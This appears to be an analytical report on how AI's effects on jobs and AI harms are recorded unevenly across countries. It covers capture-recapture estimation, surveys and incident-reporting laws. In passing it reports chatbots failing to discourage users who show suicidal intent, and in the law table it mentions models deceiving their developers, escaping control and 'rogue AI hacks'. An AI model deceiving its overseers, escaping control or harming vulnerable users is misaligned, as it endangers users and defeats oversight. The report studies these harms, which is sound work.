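These two findings can both be true. The American study compares occupations within a narrow age group, while the Danish one averages over workers of all ages and compares people whose workplaces adopted chatbots to different degrees. A 13% fall among the youngest workers would barely change an average in which they are a small minority. The countries also differ, and the Danish data end in 2024, before AI systems could complete long tasks on their own. The Danish null result is decent evidence that chatbots had little immediate effect on pay, but weak evidence about the effects of the agents that firms use now.

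The World Bank calls the evidence from rich countries inconclusive. That seems right for total employment, but the evidence of an effect on young people in exposed jobs is much stronger.

### When the adopter and the worker live in different countries

If an American bank replaces its contracted call centre in Manila with a chatbot, the jobs are lost in the Philippines, but a count by place of adoption would record the harm in the United States.

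If an American bank replaces call-centre workers in the Philippines with a chatbot, American employment statistics don't cover the lost jobs. Trade figures might show that the bank bought fewer services from abroad, but not why. A Philippine labour survey with a big enough sample would record fewer people working in call centres, but it doesn't usually include a question about whether a foreign client had bought a chatbot. Freelancers' losses are even easier to miss. Surveys normally count anyone who worked for at least an hour in the past week as employed, so a Pakistani designer who has lost nine of her ten clients is still counted.

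The World Bank argues that poorer countries have lost fewer jobs because their firms have adopted less AI. That makes sense for a shop in Nairobi whose owner might buy software to replace a cashier, but not for someone whose employer sells to foreigners, because the decision that matters is made abroad by firms that have adopted AI heavily.

In Betai and Chen's results, job advertisements suggest that rich countries have been hit harder, while contracts on the freelancing platform suggest that poorer countries have. The advertisements mostly measure demand from employers in the same country, and the platform measures demand from abroad. Low adoption at home may protect most Kenyan workers, but it does little to protect a Kenyan who writes product descriptions for a British retailer.

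Statistical offices could reduce this gap by asking workers whether their main client or their employer's main customers are abroad. Comparing the answers before and after foreign firms adopt AI would at least put the job and the adopter in the same data set, though it wouldn't prove what caused a job loss.

### What the data cover

| Data | Where available | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll and official registers | The United States, Denmark and some other rich countries | Informal work, and workers employed abroad |
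| Online job advertisements | Many countries, unevenly | Jobs that firms fill by word of mouth, and existing staff who lose their jobs |
| Freelancing platforms | Workers in over 100 countries | What people do after leaving the platform |
| Company announcements | Mostly large firms | Jobs left unfilled, and the real reason for cuts |
| Labour-force surveys | Most countries, some only occasionally | The cause of a loss and the customer's country |

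The countries with the most exposed jobs also have the best data, so researchers are more likely to detect an effect there even if the true effect is the same elsewhere. In the formula, p is higher for a lost job in Ohio than for one in Lahore.

Informal work is the largest gap in the data. According to the World Bank, almost 90% of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. A street letter-writer or neighbourhood translator whose customers now use ChatGPT would not appear in any of the first four rows of the table.

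Surveys of employers don't fill the gap. The World Bank asked more than 4,200 firms in the United States and six developing countries what they expected from AI, and few expected to cut jobs. On average, firms expected AI to increase their workforces by 6% or 7% in three years. The survey covered only formal firms with at least five employees. Managers may also be optimistic about their own firms, and a firm that expects to grow by taking a rival's customers wouldn't count the jobs the rival loses.

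### Which regional claims survive

Rich countries have a larger share of jobs that AI could replace. Every index shows this, and evidence that workers in poorer countries do fewer analytical tasks strengthens the conclusion. The size of the gap is much less certain. Estimated exposure in rich countries ranges from about two to four times that in the poorest.

Developing countries have 80% of the world's workers, according to the World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*. If 4.5% of their jobs and 14.2% of jobs elsewhere are at risk, more than half of the world's at-risk jobs (about 56%) are in developing countries. The percentages help a government judge how likely its citizens are to lose work, but an organisation deciding where to send retraining money should look at the totals.

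Among advertised jobs with domestic employers, AI has so far displaced workers mainly in rich countries. This is not true of cross-border freelancing, and nobody has shown whether it is true of outsourcing. There is fairly good evidence that AI has reduced entry-level office hiring in South Asia, although the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on which jobs a researcher counts.

Most African countries have exposure scores but almost no data on observed effects. The World Bank found no significant change outside rich countries, but it pooled Africa with much larger advertising markets such as India and Brazil, so the result can't show that African workers have been unaffected. Africa's low exposure scores make large losses unlikely for now. However, Egypt and Morocco have built up exports of office services to foreign clients, and young graduates there already struggle to find formal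 work. Job losses in those countries would barely change the continental average but would be serious for people who had trained for the industry.

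## How to estimate harms that nobody recorded

If a scammer in Kenya uses a chatbot to write his messages and the person he cheats tells nobody, the loss will not appear in any news report, police record or database. Researchers in other fields use incomplete records to estimate the number of fish in a reservoir, killings by the police and people in forced labour. Some of their methods could work for AI harms, but the assumptions behind them tend to be least reliable in the countries with the fewest records.

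### Two overlapping lists

Suppose two organisations in one country each keep a list of people who lost money to AI fraud. One list has 120 names, the other has 40, and 30 names are on both. The long list includes 30 of the 40 people on the short one, or 75%. If being on the short list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the long one, the long list should include about 75% of all victims, so there would be about 160 victims in total.

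As a formula:

T = n1 × n2 / m

Two overlapping lists of victims give an estimate of the number of harms that happened, T = n1 × n2 / m, where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of cases on both. If the lists name 120 and 40 people, and 30 people are on both, then T = 120 × 40 / 30 = 160. Together the lists name 130 people (120 + 40 − 30), so about 30 victims are on neither. Statisticians usually write N instead of T, but here N is the recorded count in N = E × h × p, where E × h is the number of harms that happened.

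This is the simplest form of capture-recapture, which biologists first used to count fish (Binette and Steorts, 2021, *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*). Governments now use versions with more lists. In a British study of modern slavery, the lists named 2,744 potential victims, and about 92% of them were on only one list. So little overlap suggests that many victims were on none, and the Home Office estimated that there were between 10,000 and 13,000 victims in 2013.

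Small lists make the estimate unstable. *Chapman's formula*, a small-sample version that *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses to count infections, gives 159 victims in the example, with a 95% interval from 135 to 183. Real lists of AI harms can be far shorter. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual American cases of chatbots and self-harm in the AIID and three in the AIM, but didn't say how many appeared in both. If all three AIM cases did, the formula would give a total of six. If only one did, it would give 13.

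Someone also has to decide which cases match. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes how hard this can be. A Dutch algorithm helped to wrongly accuse many families of benefit fraud, and an editor could record this as one incident or as one per family. If one list had a single record and another had a thousand, m would be meaningless.

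### Lists that share a source

The bigger problem for AI harms is that the lists aren't independent. Suppose 1,000 people in a country lost money to AI fraud, newspapers reported 160 of the cases, and two databases collected their cases only from newspapers. If one database found 75% of the published cases and the other found 25%, they would have 120 and 40 cases, with 30 in common. The formula would again give 160, which is the number of cases that reached the newspapers, and would miss the other 840 because they had no chance of being on either list.

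The error is larger where there is less press coverage. The table compares two invented countries with the same number of victims and the same two databases.

| | Strong press | Thin press |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases in newspapers | 800 | 16 |
| Database 1 | 600 | 12 |
| Database 2 | 200 | 4 |
| In both | 150 | 3 |
| Estimated victims | 800 | 16 |

The estimate is 20% too low in the first country and too low by a factor of more than 60 in the second. Anyone who compared the two estimates would conclude that the first country had 50 times as many victims as the second, which is exactly the ratio of newspaper coverage between them.

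Newspapers also cover some cases more than others, so even published cases aren't equally likely to be listed. A deepfake of a famous person gets many articles and probably ends up in both databases, while a shopkeeper's loss gets one article and may end up in neither. This also increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, corrected for this sort of bias in a count of people killed by American police. Government statisticians had used two lists to estimate 7,427 deaths over eight years, including 2,103 on neither list. But 26 states had found deaths for one list solely through public media, and a victim prominent enough to make the news was probably also more likely to be on the other list. Lum and Ball measured how strongly lists of killings overlapped in Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra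 Leone and Syria, where they had three or more lists. Between 68% and 93% of the pairs of lists overlapped more than independent lists would. When they assumed similar overlap in the United States, the estimate rose to about 10,000.

That correction multiplies the estimated number of unlisted deaths by about 2.4. In the example with 120 and 40 names, it would raise that estimate from 30 to about 70 and the estimated total to about 200. If the true total were 1,000, there would be 870 unlisted victims and the right multiplier would be 29. A correction taken from lists of killings would therefore be much too small for two databases compiled from the same newspapers.

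A third list helps researchers estimate how much the other two depend on each other, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. The obvious third list for AI harms is the AIAAIC repository, but Jiao and colleagues note that it relies mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting, as do the AIID and the AIM. A harm that never became public is on none of these lists, however many there are. Binette and Steorts stress that the lists can't show whether the assumption linking listed to unlisted cases is true.

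Pooling the databases doesn't solve this either. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combines 1,200 entries from the AIID, 1,478 from the AIAAIC and 7,027 from the AIM. It treats each entry as a separate observation, so an incident in all three counts three times, and m can't be worked out from the total of 9,705. In aviation, *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) combines accident records from many official sources and gives no capture-recapture estimate, because the compilations that could have served as a second list were already among its sources. Omitting the estimate seems right for the AI databases too.

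### Finding an independent list

A better approach would be to merge the news-based databases into one list and compare it with a source that doesn't come from the news. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* describes a similar approach to counting deaths. Two official sources depended so heavily on each other that the researchers combined them and used church records as the second list.

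For AI fraud, the second list might come from a bank's refund department, a consumer helpline or a mobile-money company. For election misinformation, Nepal's field monitors come close to providing such a list, because they recorded suspicious posts whether or not a fact-checker had seen them. The lists would need enough detail to match cases, which is hard when newspapers withhold victims' names and banks can't share them. A trusted body such as a statistics office could match the cases and publish only the counts.

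Lists that look independent can also make the estimate too high. If newspapers mostly covered fraud in the capital and a charity's helpline mostly served rural provinces, few cases would be on both lists, and the formula would overestimate the number of unrecorded victims. Estimating each region separately would reduce this error, but each region would need enough cases.

### Estimating harm from usage data

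Mengesha and colleagues took a different route for chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They multiplied published figures to estimate how many conversations failed, meaning that the chatbot didn't discourage the user: about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. For December 2025, the steps are roughly these:

1. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users worldwide, and about 18% were in the United States, which makes 153 million.
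2. ChatGPT had a little over 60% of web traffic to the main chatbots, so all chatbots together had about 243 million weekly users in the country.
3. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which makes about 365,000 people.
4. By then, about 8% of ChatGPT's responses in such conversations were undesirable, which makes about 29,000 failed conversations a week.

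The same steps for January 2024 give 34 million weekly users and, with a failure rate of 60%, about 31,000 failed conversations a week. So the weekly number was about the same at the start and end of the two years, although the yearly total rose by two thirds. Failures rose to roughly 140,000 a week in July 2025 as the number of users multiplied and the failure rate stayed at 60%. They then fell because OpenAI's newer models failed much less often. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two whole years can't show such a rise and fall.

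I trust the direction of these figures more than their size. The failure rates come from tests on difficult conversations, so the rate in ordinary ones may have been lower. The estimate also assumes that other chatbots fail as often as ChatGPT does.

Still, the estimate is 4 million failed conversations, while the AIID records six individual cases and the AIM three. Most of those conversations presumably didn't end in physical harm, so the gap isn't a fair measure of how many deaths the databases miss. It does show that you can learn little about how chatbots behave by counting news stories.

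Mengesha and colleagues made their estimate only for American users, but anyone could do the same multiplication for another country. India has about 100 million weekly ChatGPT users. At 0.15% and a failure rate of 8%, that would be 12,000 failed conversations a week, compared with about 18,000 in the United States. But this calculation assumes the same rate per user in both countries, so it can't show whether chatbots fail more often in Hindi, or whether Indians are more or less likely to confide in them. The estimate works for the United States because the question was about change over time, and OpenAI had published how its models changed. To compare countries, a researcher would need both percentages for each one.

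Proxy estimates of fraud have the same weakness. Mengesha and colleagues cite American surveys from 2005 to 2017, in which about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private body that handles consumer complaints). They therefore multiply the number of complaints to the FBI about cryptocurrency investment scams by 20 and get about 1.24 million victims in 2025. If only 1% of victims complained in another country, the multiplier there should be 100, and using 20 would miss four fifths of the victims.

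### When to give no figure

Mengesha and colleagues rank estimates by the evidence behind them. The best come directly from an authoritative source, such as a register of car crashes. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources, as in the self-harm case. If those are too weak, the analyst asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a hundredfold, or the experts can't agree, the analyst should not give an estimate.

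Their work on deepfake investment scams shows why the rule is useful. A language model's estimate of the number of victims in the AIID's American entries for 2025 ranged from 23 to 970,166, because some entries described one person and others described campaigns with huge audiences. The FBI's figures didn't resolve the uncertainty, since nobody knows how many of the complaints involved deepfakes or how many people the scammers approached. Mengesha and colleagues thought exposure was probably rising faster than harm but classified the trend as unknown.

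Their software also does not report a trend if it finds fewer than three matching incidents in either period. Few African countries could meet that threshold. If South Africa accounts for 12 of the AIID's roughly 68 African records, the other countries average about one each over six and a half years.

People may read a missing estimate as zero, so a map of AI harms should show "no estimate" in a different colour from "few harms". Publishing the gaps might also encourage governments to fill them, which Mengesha and colleagues see as one purpose of the rule.

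### Biases that cancel over time

A researcher may be able to tell whether harms are increasing without knowing how many happened. Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel when the same method measures two periods, because p, the probability that a harm is recorded, drops out if it hasn't changed. It doesn't drop out of a comparison between two countries, since each has its own p.

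Growth rates are safer to compare than counts. If country A's records rise from 50 to 100 and country B's rise from 5 to 15, harm has doubled in A and tripled in B, provided that p, the share of harms that get recorded, stayed the same within each country. The growth rates still don't show which country has more harm. A rise from 5 to 15 could also come from one new volunteer, as the AIID's searches in the Balkans showed.

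Even within one place, p probably changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, gives two reasons why the share of incidents recorded in the AIID changes. People report more incidents when AI attracts more public attention, but each incident may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. According to the paper, the second effect is probably much stronger. If so, flat incident counts would hide growing harm, and the share recorded would probably change at different times in countries that adopted AI at different times. Aviation has a similar problem despite decades of practice. NASA states that its voluntary safety reports can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen or to find a stable trend, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes.

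### Asking people what happened to them

A survey that asks a random sample of people about harm they have suffered can find harms that no journalist, police officer or editor noticed. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys for harms that are very common, such as sexual deepfakes, or too private for anyone to report.

Few surveys cover several countries at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one in ten countries, in which 2.2% of people said that someone had generated intimate imagery of them without their consent. This concerns images, not text. In a country with 40 million adults, 2.2% would be 880,000 people, more than 500 times the AIID's 1,618 records for the whole world. Either the databases omit almost all such abuse or many people answered wrongly, and probably both are true to some extent.

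Mistaken answers can greatly inflate a survey's estimate of a rare harm. If the true rate were 1% and another 1.2% of people said yes because they misunderstood the question or wrongly suspected someone, the estimate would be about 2.2%. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. With 1,000 respondents in a country, 2.2% is 22 people, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%, so a survey of that size couldn't reliably rank a country at 2% against one at 3%.

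Shame and fear also differ between countries. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) found that many women saw legal action over a deepfake as inaccessible or risky and preferred to stay silent. An anonymous survey would probably reach more of these victims than the police do, but a woman whose relatives are in the room may not tell an interviewer either.

Survey researchers sometimes protect respondents' privacy with a coin toss. Everyone who gets heads says yes, and everyone who gets tails answers truthfully, so a yes doesn't reveal any one person's true answer. If 51.1% of people say yes, the true rate is about 2.2%. But the coin adds so much noise that with 1,000 people the margin of error is about six percentage points, nearly three times the true rate. The method would need many thousands of respondents in each country.

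The hardest difference between countries to remove is how often victims recognise AI. If Australians have read more about cloned voices than Ugandans have, more Australians will blame AI for the same phone call. People also can't tell whether a language model wrote a good phishing message, so no survey of victims can directly measure how often one did. A safer survey would first ask about the event, such as whether the respondent had lost money in the past year to someone pretending to be a relative, and then ask whether AI seemed to be involved. Answers to the first question could be compared across countries even if answers to the second couldn't.

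*Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants* (2026) includes a questionnaire that asks migrants for their countries of origin and residence, whether they send money home, whether scammers have targeted them and what kind of impersonation the scammers used. Knowing both countries would let a researcher place a harm in either or both. The questionnaire also asks how confident people are that they can recognise AI content, but their confidence may not match their ability. Playing each respondent a few real and cloned voices would show how much recognition differs between countries.

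A survey could also estimate p by asking victims whom they told. If 5% of American fraud victims and 1% of Kenyan ones had complained to the police, researchers could multiply the American police figures by 20 and the Kenyan figures by 100. This would be much cheaper than a survey large enough to count every type of AI harm, because researchers could keep using police records in the years between surveys.

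### Laws that require reports

Reporting laws try to raise p by making companies disclose incidents. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main ones.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones | Developers of frontier models |
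| What they must report | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The same incidents as in California |
| When it applies | High-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Already in force | 2027 |
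| Must reports be public? | No | No | No |

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Once the duties apply, companies will have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. California gives companies 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

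These laws cover few of the harms that language models cause most often. A scammer who uses a chatbot to write messages has no duty to report the crime, and the chatbot's maker may never learn of it. California's list is especially narrow. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes a case involving OpenAI that the law did not cover. New York's legislators originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but later adopted California's definition.

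More American states are passing such laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois alongside California and New York. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California implements its law will affect AI governance around the world. But India, one of the largest markets for chatbots, has no general AI law and no clear plan for one, according to *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), which proposes adding AI incidents to the country's telecoms rules instead.

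If governments published the reports that companies must file, the geographic gap in recorded harms could widen. Suppose two countries each have 100 serious AI harms, and a database built from news stories lists ten from the first country and two from the second. If a law then made companies disclose 60 harms in the first country, including those ten, the ratio of recorded harms would rise from five to 30 with no change in actual harm. Researchers could avoid this by keeping company reports separate from news-based records and by comparing only countries with similar laws.

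California's definition is less limited by location, since the version Sidhu and colleagues quote does not say where the harm must occur. A death in Lagos after an American developer lost control of a model might therefore be reportable to California's Office of Emergency Services, but Nigeria's government would have no automatic right to see the report.

Companies can also report only what they know about. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company will hear less from users who can't complain in their own language. The European Commission's draft reporting form also focuses narrowly on harm to users, whereas most of the generative AI victims Li and colleagues studied hadn't used the system.

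### Local monitors and company data

Besides national monitoring and more support for local groups in Africa, Iradukunda wants countries to share incident information through the international network of AI safety institutes and agreements with individual institutes and the EU's AI Office. She argues partly that this would make other countries safer too. Companies sell the same models worldwide, so a failure that appears first in an African country may soon appear elsewhere. Terrorist groups also pass on what they learn. She points out that Islamic State's Somali branch tested commercial drones and shared its experience with other branches.

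Local monitoring could also supply the independent list that capture-recapture needs. A team in Kampala that collected cases from market traders, churches and mobile-money agents would find harms that no newspaper had covered. Comparing its cases with the AIID's would give a first estimate of how many Ugandan cases both had missed. This conflicts slightly with Iradukunda's request that local people submit their cases to the AIID, because every case on the team's list would then also be on the AIID's, and the formula would give an estimate of zero missed cases. The team should therefore keep a dated copy of its own list and do the comparison before submitting anything.

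Monitoring teams cost less than national surveys, but their findings depend on where they look. If Uganda had a team and Tanzania didn't, Uganda would soon appear to have more AI harm. Funders could limit this bias by paying for the same number of monitors, with the same instructions, in several neighbouring countries at once.

AI companies could fill the other large gap by publishing figures for each country. Only two numbers in the self-harm estimate had to come from OpenAI: the share of users who had conversations about self-harm and the share of responses that failed. If OpenAI published both by country and language, researchers could compare h between India and the United States without relying on newspapers.

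Counts of banned accounts would be less useful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that these counts reflect how much a company invests in detection. A company that hired ten more Russian speakers would ban more Russian-speaking scammers, even if there were no more of them than before. Harm rates estimated from random samples of conversations would avoid this problem, as long as the software that labels the conversations works equally well in each language, which the companies would have to test.

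Small countries would also need larger samples than their share of users would justify. If a country had 0.2% of the world's conversations, a global sample of a million would include 2,000 from that country. If 0.15% of those involved suicidal thoughts, there would be only three, too few to estimate how often the chatbot failed. Sampling 200,000 conversations from each country would give about 300 involving suicidal thoughts. Publishing only the totals would protect individual users, although for a very small country the company might have to combine several years or leave the figure out.
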